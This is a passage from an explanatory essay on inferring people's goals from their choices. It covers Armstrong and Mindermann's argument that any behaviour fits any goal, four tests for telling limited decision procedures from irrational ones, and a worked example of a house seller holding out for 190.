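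Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem extends to every goal. For any goal and any behaviour, there is a planner that connects them, even if it ignores the goal and always produces that behaviour. A government that tries to help people get what they want by looking only at their choices could therefore be badly wrong about what would help.

Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler explanation, gives little reason to reject the backwards seller under Armstrong and Mindermann's measure of simplicity, although most people would call the idea absurdly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that could generate it. By that measure, the backwards explanation is hardly more complicated than the natural one, because a program that generates the natural explanation needs only two small additions,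 one to reverse the goal and one to reverse the planner.

The simplest explanations are also the least informative. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. Two explanations add almost nothing to this minimum:

- The person wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and succeeds every time.

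The second explanation makes everyone perfectly rational, which is the excuse that worried Simon's critics. A realistic explanation has to include more. It might add that the seller wants money, dislikes losses more than she likes gains, and gets careless when tired, along with how much each of these affects her choices. So a preference for simplicity favours the empty explanations over the realistic one.

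The length of an explanation depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the realistic explanation was a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which simple operations have short programs. They argue, but don't prove, that realistic explanations are longer. The result about reversed goals doesn't depend on that claim.

They conclude that an observer needs extra assumptions about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. People make such assumptions all the time and often agree on them. Nearly everyone assumes that a person selling a house would rather have more money than less. Economists who infer preferences from choices assume that people choose what they prefer. A critic who calls the seller irrational therefore relies on assumptions about her goals as much as someone who defends her does.

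Evidence about how a person decides can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand. Only one pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been betting with great confidence. She can fold, or call and compare hands. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he will win. An observer who could see whether she was reasoning about the cards or about Bob could tell which explanation was right.

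This supports Simon's view that economists should study how people decide as well as what they choose. But the observer still has to make assumptions about which parts of Alice's thinking represent the cards and which represent Bob.

### Four tests

Once an observer has made a reasonable assumption about someone's goal, they can use four kinds of evidence to help distinguish a limited procedure from an irrational one.

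One test is whether anyone has measured the limit separately from the choice it is supposed to explain. *Inquiry under bounds (Part 1)* distinguishes internal limits, such as ability and effort, from external ones imposed by the environment. An investigator can often check either kind separately. A memory test shows how much a person can remember, and a record of emails shows what they knew. If the only evidence that someone finds forms difficult is that she didn't fill one in, the difficulty doesn't explain why she didn't.

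One test is whether behaviour changes with the stakes and the time available. If letting employees join a pension scheme with a single click doesn't increase enrolment, effort probably wasn't what kept them out. But a failure to respond doesn't prove irrationality, because some good rules of thumb ignore the stakes, and extra time won't help a doctor who has never learned how to handle the probabilities in a medical test.

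**Would another procedure that takes no more effort do better in the same environment?** This is the most important test for a charge of irrationality, because it compares what people did with what they could have done, rather than with what economic man would do. For the charge to hold, the person must also have had a fair chance to find the better procedure. A doctor who knows how to turn percentages into numbers of patients, and has time to do it, has little excuse for answering 95%.

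The same test applies to decisions made in anger. The furious shopper could have waited ten minutes before deciding, which would have taken no more thought, so he was not doing his best, even though anger probably limits what a person can work out.

If a person corrects a choice on reflection, that is good evidence that the choice was a mistake, but the correction can depend on who explains the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Tversky argued for one answer to a choice problem, and some participants reversed their earlier view of what was rational. An investigator should therefore present the arguments for both sides and check whether the correction lasts. It is also better to ask before the person knows the outcome, because people judge the same thinking more harshly after a bad result.

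### The seller who holds out for 190

The house sale gives these tests something definite to work on. As before, the seller gets one offer a week and has to take the fourth if the house is still unsold. Holding out for 190 (in thousands of euros) was a poor rule when offers ranged evenly from 100 to 200. Suppose the seller knows that the range is either that or 140 to 240, but not which. Here are the expected prices for three simple rules:

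| Rule | Offers from 100 to 200 | Offers from 140 to 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Hold out for 190 | 162.2 | 211.9 |
| Start at 190 and come down by 20 each week | 171.8 | 208.4 |
| Hold out for 190, but switch to 160 after any offer below 140 | 168.0 | 211.9 |

If offers really range from 140 to 240, holding out for 190 is a good rule, because the best possible plan would bring in only about 2 more on average. The seller still has a one in eight chance of receiving three offers below 190 and having to accept whatever comes in the fourth week. If that offer is 145, the seller has been unlucky, and the rule doesn't need correcting.

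Now suppose the seller is ill-informed because an experienced estate agent has said to expect offers of 140 to 240, when they actually range from 100 to 200. Compared with holding out, coming down by 20 each week would gain 9.6 in the lower market and lose 3.5 in the higher one, so holding out is the better of the two rules for anyone at least 74% sure that the agent is right. Offers of 150 and 165 wouldn't change that, because any offer between 140 and 200 is equally likely in both markets. An investigator can test this defence by finding the agent's letter and checking that it arrived before the first offer.

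The defence fails as soon as someone offers 120, which could not happen if the agent were right. In the lower market, there is a 64% chance of at least one offer below 140 in the first two weeks. Suppose the offer of 120 comes in the first week. The seller understands what it implies, still insists on 190, and turns down 175 in the second week. The third rule in the table is almost as easy to follow as the first. It does just as well in the higher market and earns the seller 5.8 more in the lower one. Uncertainty about which market this is therefore cannot justify ignoring the low offer, and refusing 175 is irrational if the seller wants money.

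The other tests could strengthen or weaken that verdict. If each further week without a sale starts to cost 5 in loan interest, a seller who is weighing up the money should become willing to accept less. A seller whose minimum price stays the same is probably not weighing it up. The investigator could also show the seller the table before the fourth offer arrives. A seller who says "I should have come down after the first week" has recognised a mistake.

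But the seller might reply that 190 is what the house cost, and that selling for any less would feel like a defeat. For someone who cares only about getting at least 190, turning down 175 is the right choice, because accepting it would guarantee failure, while refusing leaves a 19% chance that one of the last two offers will reach 190. We can't tell from the refusal whether this was the seller's goal all along or an excuse made up afterwards, but we might be able to tell from what the seller told the agent before the first offer.
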